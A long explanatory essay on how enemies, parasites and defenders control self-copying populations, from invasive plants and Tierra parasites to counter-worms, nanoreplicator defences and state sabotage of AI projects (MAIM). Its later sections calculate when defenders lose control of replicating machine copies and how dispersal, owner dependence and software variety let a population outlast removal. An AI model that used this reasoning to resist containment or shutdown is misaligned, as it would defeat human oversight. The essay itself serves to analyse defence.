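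The best test is to bring the enemy back. Prickly pear cactus had covered vast areas of Australian farmland when the government released an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, in 1926. Its caterpillars destroyed most of the dense stands within about a decade. This is strong evidence that the right enemy can hold this cactus down, but people remember such successes more easily than the many cases in which an introduced insect failed to control a weed. A less risky test is to protect some plants with insecticide or fungicide. If an introduced plant has escaped its enemies, the treatment should help its native competitors more.

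#### How long the advantage lasts

Enemies eventually accumulate as they arrive from the old range or as local ones adapt to the new host. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, studied 124 European plant species in North America. Species introduced 400 years before the study had six times as many pathogens as those introduced 40 years before it. If the number of pathogens rises as a power of the time since introduction, doubling that time multiplies the number by about 1.7.

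This comparison is between species, and plants that arrived early have also had longer to spread, which exposes them to more pathogens and gives botanists more chances to record them. So we cannot use it to predict how fast any one species will acquire enemies. A plant with more recorded pathogens is also not necessarily held down by them, since local generalists may do little damage.

The same sequence can occur among microbes, probably much faster. In the simulations that Mitarai and colleagues describe, newly arrived bacteria often reached large populations, then declined as new phages and competitors arrived. A newcomer's early abundance is therefore weak evidence that it will stay abundant. But forty years with few enemies is enough time for a plant to spread across a continent, and even if enemies later reduce its numbers, the species it displaced may not return.

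## Machine replicators and hunters that also multiply

Phages can hold down a fast-growing host because every infection turns the host's material into more phages. The enemies of machine replicators often don't multiply this way. Antivirus software, for instance, does not become more common by deleting worms. The calculations for phages therefore apply directly only to machines whose enemies multiply by feeding on them. Researchers have observed such enemies among self-copying programs in simulated computers, and have modelled them among imaginary space probes. The two best-known computer worms that remove other worms are not clear examples, because they could spread without their prey.

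| Enemy | Specific to its prey? | Do more prey produce more enemies? | Present before the prey spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasites in Tierra, a simulated computer | Partly: they use any host whose copying code they can find | Yes | No, they arose from hosts by mutation |
| Parasites in Avida, a similar system | Partly: they must share a function with the host | Yes | No, experimenters added them |
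| Welchia, a worm that removed the worm Blaster | Only in what it deleted | No | No, it came a week later |
| Hajime, a worm that shut out the worm Mirai | No | No | No, it came later |
| Active shields (a proposal) | No, they would fight many kinds of replicator | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Freitas's defensive robots (a calculation) | They would have to be | No | Yes, in stockpiles |
| Predator space probes (a simulation) | Yes | Yes | No, though the simulation starts both together |

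### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. He simulated the machine partly so that nothing that evolved in it could spread to real computers. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and the first program, 80 instructions long, could only copy itself. Random errors mutated the programs. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that had made many errors. The reaper fixed the total population, as grazers do in the marine models.

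Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a single mutation made a program misjudge its own length and copy only its first 45 instructions, which left out the copying routine. Programs in Tierra can run but not overwrite each other's code, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine. Ray (1996) reports in *parasites* that such parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

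A parasite could search only a limited distance for a host, typically 200 to 400 instructions in either direction. About 375 of the original programs were enough to set off the reaper. With that many hosts placed at random and a limit of 200, a parasite would have two or three hosts within reach on average, and only about 8 per cent of parasites would have none, compared with about 82 per cent if there were 30 hosts. A failed search counted as an error and brought the parasite closer to deletion. The parasites therefore died off when hosts were scarce, and the hosts then recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations went through Lotka–Volterra cycles.

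Unlike phages, these parasites did not damage the program whose code they used, and harmed it only by competing for space. The reaper caused the deaths, so a large number of parasites probably shortened the lives of all the hosts, including any that no parasite had used.

Ray also tested whether a parasite could preserve diversity. He started with 20 sizes of host, again without mutation and in conditions that favoured small programs. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. In a repeat run with the 45-instruction parasite, 15 host sizes were still present after 35 million instructions. This supports the diversity claim, and Ray compared it to the effect of a keystone predator. However, he described only one run of each kind, and the number of surviving sizes does not show which ones the parasite held back. A narrow host range also cannot explain the result,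 because a single parasite had the effect that the marine models attribute to a whole set of specialised phages.

#### Immune hosts

In runs with mutation, some 79-instruction hosts became immune. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little, then died out. Immune hosts could dominate the memory for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing. A sequence of images published by Ray shows parasites multiplying among common hosts until the hosts become rare. Immune hosts then appear, spread and bring the parasites close to extinction.

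The marine models predict this outcome if resistance brings no competitive disadvantage, and in Tierra the disadvantage seems to have been very small. In a separate trial, a 79-instruction program and an 80-instruction one competed on equal terms. Immunity was not always permanent, though. Ray tested 15 variants of a 51-instruction parasite against an immune host, and one could live on that host.

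Other hosts did more than resist parasites. When a parasite ran their code, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves. These hosts, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, drove the parasites to extinction and then dominated the community. Prey can therefore permanently eliminate an enemy that multiplies on them, and may end up more dominant than before.

### Parasites in Avida

Tierra's parasites arose by accident, whereas *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled comparison in Avida, another system of self-copying programs. A host in Avida obtains resources by performing a logical function, such as changing every 0 in a binary number to 1 and every 1 to 0. A parasite can infect a host only if they share at least one function, and it then takes 80 per cent of the host's processor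 time. The parasites have no other source of energy, as *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains, so they depend on their hosts as completely as phages do.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, all starting from one type of host that performed only the simplest function. The most complex function evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. Complex functions brought no extra resources and could slow replication, so their main advantage was that fewer parasites could perform them. As in the kill-the-winner models, types that would otherwise have had no advantage succeeded because of parasites.

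But rarity protected a host less than it does in the simplest phage model. Most hosts performed a single function, while parasites often performed four or five, including some that hosts had already abandoned. A host that returned to an old function would therefore still meet parasites able to infect it. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' memory. They tested its importance with a version in which only one mutant host or parasite survived each step, which removed most of the parasites' diversity. In that version, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

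They also fixed the mix of parasites halfway through the experiment, so that it could no longer change in response to the hosts. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites kept evolving. Even the evolving parasites died out in 12 of the original 50 populations, nearly always after the hosts had evolved one of the two most complex functions.

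The experiment measured the complexity of the hosts, not the number of coexisting types, so it does not directly test the diversity claim. *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* cites other work in Avida on how parasites maintain host diversity. Because the system's designers decided what makes a host vulnerable, the results show that the mechanism can work among programs, but not that it will arise on real networks. Ray thought ordinary worms and viruses were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to normal machine code stops it working.

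### Worms that remove other worms

People have nevertheless released worms to fight other worms on real networks. Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and Welchia on 18 August, according to a chronology presented to NANOG, a group of North American network operators. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) reports that Blaster infected at least 100,000 Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same flaw and through an older one. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) describes how Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found and tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster used.

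Welchia did some of its worst damage where there was no Blaster to remove. The US Navy and Marine Corps shared a large internal network that had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software could recognise that worm, but the software could not yet recognise Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia's traffic nearly stopped web services on 50,000 computers. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it. According to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), Welchia also overloaded the network of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had coped with Blaster. OODA Loop reports that it reached Air Canada too. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver thought the Navy's experience should end the case for defensive worms.

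Welchia's effect on Blaster is much harder to measure. Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* quotes the security firm Symantec's estimate that Blaster infections had fallen by 15 to 20 per cent in 48 hours. But computer owners were also installing the repair and removing Blaster themselves during that period, so we cannot attribute the fall to Welchia. Welchia did not eliminate Blaster either. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Blaster was still reaching new computers as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones.

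Hajime and Mirai had a similar relationship. In 2016, Mirai spread through cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords, and its operators used hundreds of thousands of these devices to flood websites with traffic. Hajime, which researchers noticed that October, infected the same kinds of device and closed some of the network ports that Mirai used. Estimates of its size in 2017 ranged from tens of thousands of devices to about 300,000. Researchers found no attack function in it, although its unknown controller could have added one. Nobody knows how many Mirai infections it prevented. Hajime ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it and left the device open to infection by Mirai or another worm.

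#### Hunters that need their prey and rivals that do not

Welchia could multiply on any vulnerable computer, with or without Blaster, and it spread through the Navy's network, which had no Blaster. In ecological terms, it was a competitor that used the same machines as Blaster and also killed it. More Blaster infections would not have produced more copies of Welchia, and eliminating Blaster would not have caused Welchia to decline. Hajime did not need Mirai to multiply either.

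A worm that could multiply only on infected machines would behave more like a phage. Toyoizumi and Kara (2002) modelled predator programs with the Lotka–Volterra equations and looked for a way to eliminate the virus while keeping the predators few. In their model, predators increase only if the average copy finds more than one infected machine before it disappears. If 100,000 machines are infected and a predator tries the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses at random, it will find an infected machine about once in 43,000 attempts. If each copy deletes itself after a day on average, it must make more than 43,000 attempts a day for the predators to increase. A predator that makes exactly 43,000 attempts a day would hold the prey at 100,000 infected machines, which is equivalent to the threshold abundance.

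The designer of a hunter can lower the threshold in a way that evolution cannot easily match, by making copies that never delete themselves. The threshold then falls to zero, and the hunters can in principle keep searching until they find the last infected machine. However, the hunters then stay on the network permanently and keep producing traffic. Internet News reported that one copycat version of Welchia would not remove itself until 2004.

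The delay matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the prey worm starts from one copy and multiplies at a rate r, and someone releases a single copy of a rival worm T days later, which multiplies at a rate R. While vulnerable machines are plentiful, the prey number e^(rt) after t days and the rivals number e^(R(t − T)). The two numbers are equal when

*t = RT / (R − r).*

A rival released a week after its prey catches up 14 days after the prey's release if it multiplies twice as fast, and after 77 days if it multiplies only 10 per cent faster. At equal speed, it never catches up while there are still machines to infect. Before a faster rival catches up, the prey may already have reached most of the vulnerable machines, much as a host can exhaust its phosphate before its phages become numerous.

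A hunter that needs its prey starts even more slowly, because infected machines are rare at first. It can speed up as they become common, so the overshoot formula describes it better than the equation above. For either kind of worm, repairing the machines beforehand would usually be safer, since the same repair blocks both the prey and the hunter.

### Defences against self-copying machines

The remaining cases are physical machines that nobody has built, so the evidence consists of calculations and simulations. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control and consume living things. He proposed "active shields", automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells fight germs. These shields would be in place before the replicators spread, unlike most of a newcomer's enemies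 in nature.

A shield would also have to recognise many kinds of replicator, including ones its designers had never seen. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. Welchia, which disrupted networks it was supposed to protect, makes this worry more plausible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, however, argues that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

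#### How fast a runaway replicator might spread

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed replication, the descendants of a single replicator could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

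Replicators that drifted on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, although an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Shortages of some elements might also slow them down. Sulphur is so scarce in living things that copying could be up to 41 times slower in the designs Freitas considered.

Waste heat sets a more general limit on how fast replicators can multiply. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules. At that rate, replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would produce more heat and be easier to detect, and eventually they would boil or burn their food.

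In one of his examples, replicators with a copying time of 100 seconds keep the Earth's average surface temperature at or below 27 °C. They reach this limit when they weigh 0.001 per cent as much as all living things. Their last 17 doublings then take about seven months instead of about 20 minutes. This slowdown gives the defenders time, but it comes from crowding, as when a bacterial population runs out of phosphate, and not from any enemy.

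Peter McCluskey doubts that the heat would give so much warning. Replicators might first kill living things by cutting them into pieces, and postpone the chemical work that releases most of the heat. The biosphere would then be dead long before the replicators had finished converting it. This objection seems serious because Freitas's calculation measures how long replicators would take to convert living matter rather than to kill it.

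#### Defenders that do not multiply

Freitas proposed stockpiling robots that could not copy themselves, which would avoid adding a second dangerous replicator. They could hold a population of replicators steady if

*mass of defenders ≥ mass of replicators × (time to find and disable one / time a replicator needs to copy itself).*

If a replicator copies itself in 100 seconds and a defender takes 10 seconds to find and disable one, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass. If the search takes 1,000 seconds because the replicators are well hidden, the defenders need ten times the replicators' mass. This is the escape size K/r from the section on saturation, in terms of mass and time. Freitas expects defenders to need much less time than replicators, because it is usually easier to wreck a complicated machine than to build one. But the stockpile of defenders does not grow with the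 threat, so its owners must decide beforehand how large an outbreak it should be able to stop.

His hardest case is "gray dust", replicators that float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. In his example, their numbers grow about 2.7-fold every 46 minutes. A single replicator could multiply enough to block out the sun in two days, if we ignore the time its copies need to spread around the world. Instruments that detect a 1 per cent dimming of sunlight would give only about 3.5 hours' warning. A monitor that could detect a hundred-millionth of the final mass would give about 14 hours.

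The proposed response is to launch 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites. They would carry a fine net that covers the whole Earth and sinks through the atmosphere in about 24 hours. With 3.5 hours of warning, the net would be too slow to prevent the darkness. Freitas argues that the defenders could catch up afterwards, because the replicators would shade one another and stop growing exponentially.

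This argument works only if the net catches almost every replicator. Once the air cleared, any survivors would have full sunlight again. If one replicator in a million escaped, the population could recover in less than 11 hours, well before another sweep was complete. Freitas allows for several sweeps, and describes a version with 10,000 times as much net that could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. That version looks more promising, because it would remove replicators faster than they could copy themselves.

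The defenders would also have to tell replicators from ordinary dust. Replicators dense enough to cause full darkness would number about 500 million per cubic metre of air, but the dirtiest city air already contains about 150 million harmless particles per cubic metre. Early in an outbreak, nearly everything of roughly the right size would be harmless. Freitas therefore recommends research on distinguishing friend from foe, continuous monitoring, and a ban on experiments with free-living artificial replicators.

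### Predator probes in space

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if other civilisations exist, we see no sign of them. A single self-copying space probe could have descendants at every star in the galaxy within about ten million years. One explanation astronomers have considered is that copying errors turn some probes into predators, which multiply by taking other probes apart for materials and keep their numbers too low for us to notice.

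Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated this with Lotka–Volterra equations at 500 stars, with both kinds of probe travelling between neighbouring stars. In his standard case, the resources at each star could support 20,000 prey. The predator population holds steady when there are 1,000 prey at a star, so the prey settle near that number. By this calculation, predators reduce the total from ten million prey to about 500,000. They control the prey in the same sense as the phage in the chemostat, which held its host to about a twentieth of what the resources allowed. This reduction would not explain why we see no probes, because about a thousand would remain at each star.

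When Forgan made prey growth rates or resources differ between stars, the populations kept oscillating instead of settling, but many prey still survived. He concluded that predators do not solve the paradox. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticises some of his assumptions and how he set up the equations, but reaches the same conclusion with a different model.

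Forgan's result depends heavily on how many prey the predators need to replace their losses, and nobody can measure that for imaginary machines. If one prey per star were enough, the predators would keep the prey about a thousand times rarer. Populations that small might also die out by chance, which his equations do not allow. The simulation therefore shows only that predators could leave many probes alive.

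*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) makes a different argument, which depends less on the predators' efficiency. It points out that predators would arise by mutation behind the expanding front of prey. It also assumes that the prey already travel as fast as possible, and that predators must stop to copy themselves just as the prey do. The predators therefore cannot overtake the front in every direction. Like a rival worm that multiplies no faster than its prey, they stay behind for as long as there is new territory.

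The galaxy is finite, so the predators could eventually reach every star, but probably not soon enough to keep the prey from being seen. Forgan started predators and prey together at one star, which gave the predators an unusually early start. Even so, when few probes travelled between stars, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle.

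## Machine populations and opponents that choose their targets

Unlike phages, people who attack or defend computers choose their targets, usually by how dangerous, valuable, visible or expensive each one is. Their effort may still concentrate on the population that has grown largest, but by then it may be too large to remove.

### When attackers turn to a less common platform

For many years, criminals wrote malicious software for Windows and largely ignored Apple's Macs. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when this would change. MacSurfer, a site for news about Apple computers, describes his assumptions. Every computer is worth the same to a criminal, every Windows user runs antivirus software that stops 80 per cent of new malware, and no Mac user runs any. If s is the Macs' share of all computers and d is the share of attacks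 that antivirus software stops, the two targets are equally profitable when

*s = (1 − d)(1 − s),*

which gives

*s = (1 − d) / (2 − d).*

With d at 80 per cent, criminals should turn to Macs once Macs make up a sixth of all computers. Without antivirus software, they would wait until Macs made up half. So the less common platform loses its protection sooner if the common one is well defended.

In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs, although Macs had only about 11 per cent of the market. O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed. In a test that March, the weakest product detected 93 per cent of samples, which lowers the market-share threshold for attacks to 6.5 per cent. The best product detected 99.7 per cent, which would lower it to 0.3 per cent. But Macs had passed 6.5 per cent years earlier, so even with the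 weakest product's detection rate, the corrected model predicts an earlier wave of attacks.

The delay probably has to do with the cost of switching, which the model leaves out. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy Windows malware on an established black market but had to build their own tools for Macs. If building them costs 5 per cent of what it would be worth to infect every computer of both kinds, the threshold rises from 6.5 to about 11 per cent. That happens to match the Macs' share in 2012, but a slightly different guess about the cost would give a different threshold. A writer for SecurityBrief UK accepted O'Donnell's economic reasoning but doubted the figure of one sixth, which seems the right way to treat the model.

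These attackers respond to a platform's market share and its defences. Its growth rate matters to them only if they are planning ahead, so they may ignore a platform that doubles every year but has 1 per cent of the market. The model therefore supports the claim that enemies hold down the most abundant population, rather than the fastest-growing one. It also applies only to mass attacks. As O'Donnell pointed out, a computer that controls Iranian centrifuges is worth far more to some attackers than a home computer, however rare its software is.

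Attackers who write software are also less subject to the saturation that protects cicadas from birds. A program that can infect a thousand computers can usually infect a million with little extra effort. If the number of criminals attacking a platform rises in proportion to its users, and each criminal's program can reach every user, then each user's risk rises in proportion too. Criminals can still be saturated when each victim takes up their time, as when they negotiate a ransom.

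The market leader can respond by improving its security. In Arce's model (*Malware and Market Share*, 2016), a platform's market share settles at the square root of the ratio of its competitor's vulnerability to its own. This must mean its share relative to the competitor's, since the result is greater than one for the safer platform. A platform with four times as many users as its competitor would then have to be only a sixteenth as vulnerable. Arce concludes that leaders must keep investing more in security to hold their position. A very common platform may therefore attract the most attacks and still be safer for each user than a neglected rival.

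### Do rivals stop a rising power?

Balance-of-power theory similarly claims that states will arm themselves or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years, mostly outside modern Europe, and finds no general tendency towards balance. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin each overcame rivals that might have stopped it by acting together.

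Part of the explanation is that stopping a rising power benefits every threatened state, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. States also disagree about which neighbour is the most dangerous. A conqueror that can govern what it takes adds the defeated state's soldiers and taxes to its own. In the earlier calculation, this means each conquest raises the winner's strength and lowers K, the most that its remaining enemies can do to it. This differs from the phage case, where the enemy population gains from its host's growth.

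Eight cases are too few to show how often rivals succeed. Historians also notice empires more readily than ambitious states whose neighbours defeated them early, so the record may exaggerate how often rivals fail. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni responded to the study in the same journal in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009). A review of four books, summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory don't fit the evidence. A weak version might, in which states respond to a rising power but don't necessarily produce a balance. The evidence is enough to reject any assumption that rivals will reliably hold down the leader.

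### Would states sabotage a bid for AI dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project if it feared that project. By superintelligence they meant AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The state would first use covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

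*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the clearest reason for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The trigger is therefore how fast a project could improve, and a small project might provoke an attack before a large one. This proposal is closer than anything in the market-share models to the claim that enemies hold down the fastest-multiplying population, although an AI project is not a replicator. Unlike phages, the threat of sabotage can also work without an attack, because a government may slow its own project to avoid one.

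States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and, more recently, American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so these examples are better evidence that states will attack than that attacks will work. The paper adds that a stable arrangement would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it, but critics doubt that either condition would be met.

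#### Seeing the danger in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that states could not monitor the line they were supposed to enforce. A foreign government would have to judge a new model's abilities from a distance, when even its developers have trouble predicting them and can improve them considerably after training. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet need inspections to know when to threaten it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

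Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the limit. States could also clarify the line over time through talks or small acts of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. This timing matters most, because an ambiguous threat can make a rival cautious but cannot help a state that learns of the danger too late to respond.

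#### Delay or prevention?

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. MIRI estimates that the Stuxnet worm damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Computing hardware may be harder to destroy, because its designs and owners vary and the owners can switch it off when they notice an attack. They can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy.

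If a project's capacity grows exponentially, the delay is easy to calculate:

*delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / share of capacity that survives).*

If a project doubles its computing power every year, losing 11 per cent of it sets the project back about two months. Losing half sets it back a year, and losing 90 per cent sets it back a little over three years. Only repeated or nearly complete destruction would hold the project down for long. A MIRI author had seen tabletop exercises in which both sides sabotaged each other's projects, and the sabotage slowed progress but never stopped it.

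Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he had earlier with two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are more fragile, because the largest data centres are expensive, conspicuous and too hot to hide underground easily. Their chips also depend on a few suppliers, which a powerful state could block for months or years. How much of a project depends on any one target seems to matter more than the number of targets.

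A threat to delay a project may also fail to deter the state pursuing it. The RAND critics pointed out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. The threat might also steer it towards less alarming methods. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was loose, since their scheme relies on stopping a project beforehand rather than retaliating afterwards. A state could be deterred from trying again without knowing who had sabotaged it.

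#### Hardening the targets

The two sides give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening AI systems so that nobody is tempted to strike first. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, without a single moment when one country could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends building resilience over restricting the pace of AI.

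If states follow this advice, sabotage will become less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that projects able to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks would leave only missile attacks as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Dispersal could therefore prevent a war or remove the last check on the leader, depending on how suddenly one state could pull ahead. Mazarr's approach seems safer if progress is gradual, but if it is sudden, resilient data centres protect the project that everyone else would need to stop.

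So far, states have mostly relied on export controls, and MIRI asks why we don't already see threats or sabotage intended to halt AI progress. Rivals may not yet believe the danger is close. But the conquered states in the historical cases behaved the same way.

### How many copies a team can remove

Even opponents who choose the right target may lack the capacity to control it. The escape size K/r, derived earlier, applies to self-copying machines as well as to prey. Suppose defenders can find and remove 1,000 copies a day, which is K. If the population doubles every ten days, r is ln 2/10, or about 0.069 per day, and the defenders lose control once there are more than about 14,400 copies.

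| Doubling time | Escape size | Time for one copy to reach it | Copies after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 14,400 | 138 days | 2 |
| 1 day | 1,440 | 10.5 days | 512 |
| 12 hours | 720 | 4.7 days | 262,000 |

Faster copying lowers the escape size and gives the defenders less time to act. Even below the escape size, delay makes the population take much longer to clear. With a doubling time of ten days, the defenders would need about 17 days to clear 10,000 copies and 51 days to clear 14,000, and they would never clear 20,000.

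Human defenders can recruit help or automate their work, so K need not stay fixed. If their capacity grows exponentially at a rate k, the escape size becomes

*K / (r − k),*

where K is now their capacity at the start. Defenders who doubled their capacity every 20 days could therefore control up to about 28,900 copies that double every ten days, twice as many as before. If their capacity grew at least as fast as the copies, they would eventually win from any starting size, as long as the copies had not done their damage first. But a government or company has to decide to pay for this growth, usually before the danger is obvious to everyone.

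All of this assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time. The next table shows what happens to a million copies, with a doubling time of ten days, if the defenders have a better method.

| What the defenders can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove 1,000 copies a day | The population grows by about 71,000 on the first day |
| Disable 90% at once through a shared flaw, then remove 1,000 a day | Back to a million in about 35 days |
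| Disable 99% at once, then remove 1,000 a day | Gone in about 17 days |
| Close one site a day that holds 100,000 copies | Gone in about 17 days |
| Cut off a power supply that all copying depends on, then remove 1,000 a day | Gone in 1,000 days |

Exploiting a shared flaw reduces the population itself. It succeeds only if the survivors number fewer than the escape size, so disabling 99 per cent of the copies is enough here but 90 per cent is not. Large sites raise K, because defenders can remove a whole site in the time they would otherwise spend on one copy. Defenders who can close 100 sites a day lose control above 1,440 copies if each site holds one, but above 14.4 million if each holds 10,000. Cutting off the power reduces r to zero, so the population no longer has an escape size, although clearing it may still take years.

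Dispersal takes these advantages away, and so can the machines' usefulness to their owners. If the owners want the machines gone, a defender may need only five minutes to remove each one. If the owners depend on them and resist, each removal might take an hour. The same team could then remove only 83 a day, and the escape size would fall from 14,400 to about 1,200. Defenders may also decide that some remedies, such as cutting off the power, would do more harm than the copies. A population that its hosts protect can therefore become abundant even if it is easy to find and destroy.

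### Why identical copies fail together

A flaw is more useful to an attacker when the machines that might share it are more alike. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that the dominance of Windows made the world's computers dangerously alike. Their report came out six weeks after the Blaster worm appeared. *Monopolies and security* summarises their argument as saying that when one system is vulnerable, all are. EDRi, a European digital rights group, quotes their comparison with monoculture in farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the term "monoculture" for computers, in 1997.

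To see the effect of variety, suppose that each type of software has a 10 per cent chance per year of a flaw that lets someone disable every copy of that type, and that flaws in different types are independent.

| Equally common types | Average share lost per year | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing at least one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 34% |

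Variety does not reduce the average loss. It makes some loss more likely but a total loss very unlikely. Geer and colleagues wanted this protection for computers that people rely on, but it would protect an unwanted population equally well. Defenders facing four types would need a separate flaw in each to remove them all, and any type they missed could multiply into the space left by the others, as a resistant strain does after a phage kills its parent strain.

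Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a security risk but found both the report and the coverage of it unsatisfactory. The industry association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft, which gave readers a reason for caution but doesn't affect the report's logic. A stronger objection is that types of software are rarely independent. Different operating systems often use the same programs, and one flaw in such a program can affect them all. Flashback, for example, entered Macs through a flaw in Java, which also runs on Windows.

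Variety can also exist within a single product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to scramble parts of the code in Windows Vista so that computers would differ, and that Geer felt "total vindication". If each computer used one of 256 arrangements at random, an attack designed for one arrangement would work on only about 0.4 per cent of computers on the first attempt. An attack that doesn't depend on the arrangement would still work on all of them, so a population can be varied in one respect and identical in another.

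The remedies also show how usefulness protects a population. Geer and colleagues suggested, among other things, that Microsoft make its Office programs available for rival systems, which would have made Windows easier to replace. They did not suggest removing Windows from the world's computers.

### Takedowns that worked for a while

Police used a shared weakness against Emotet, malware that spread by sending infected emails from the computers it had taken over. The infected computers took their orders from a network of several hundred servers. In January 2021, according to Europol, authorities in eight countries jointly took control of those servers, which cut the criminals off from the infected computers. In April, the police used the same channel to make the computers delete Emotet, on a scale no team could have matched by visiting them one by one.

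Emotet was back by November 2021, when security researchers saw another criminal network, TrickBot, installing new copies. The takedown had thoroughly removed the old copies, but some people who knew how to make and distribute them remained. For a replicator with human owners, r depends partly on the owners. Unlike a bacterial population, it can restart from zero if somebody still profits from it. The police still gained about ten months, which was a substantial benefit.

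Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, depended on a single large site to spread. It used npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of code. The worm stole programmers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. GitHub, which runs npm, learnt of the attack on 14 September. By 22 September, it had reported removing more than 500 infected packages and blocking new ones that showed known signs of the worm.

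Because every copy had to pass through the registry, one company could delete copies and stop new ones, which raised K and lowered r together. But blocking known signs works only while new versions look like old ones. A changed version spread in late November 2025 and infected several hundred more packages. The company could control the worm through the registry, but not fast enough to prevent the harm. The security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 public code repositories that this version had created for stolen data, at one stage about 1,000 every half hour. At that rate, a team that responded the next morning would have been thousands of repositories behind.

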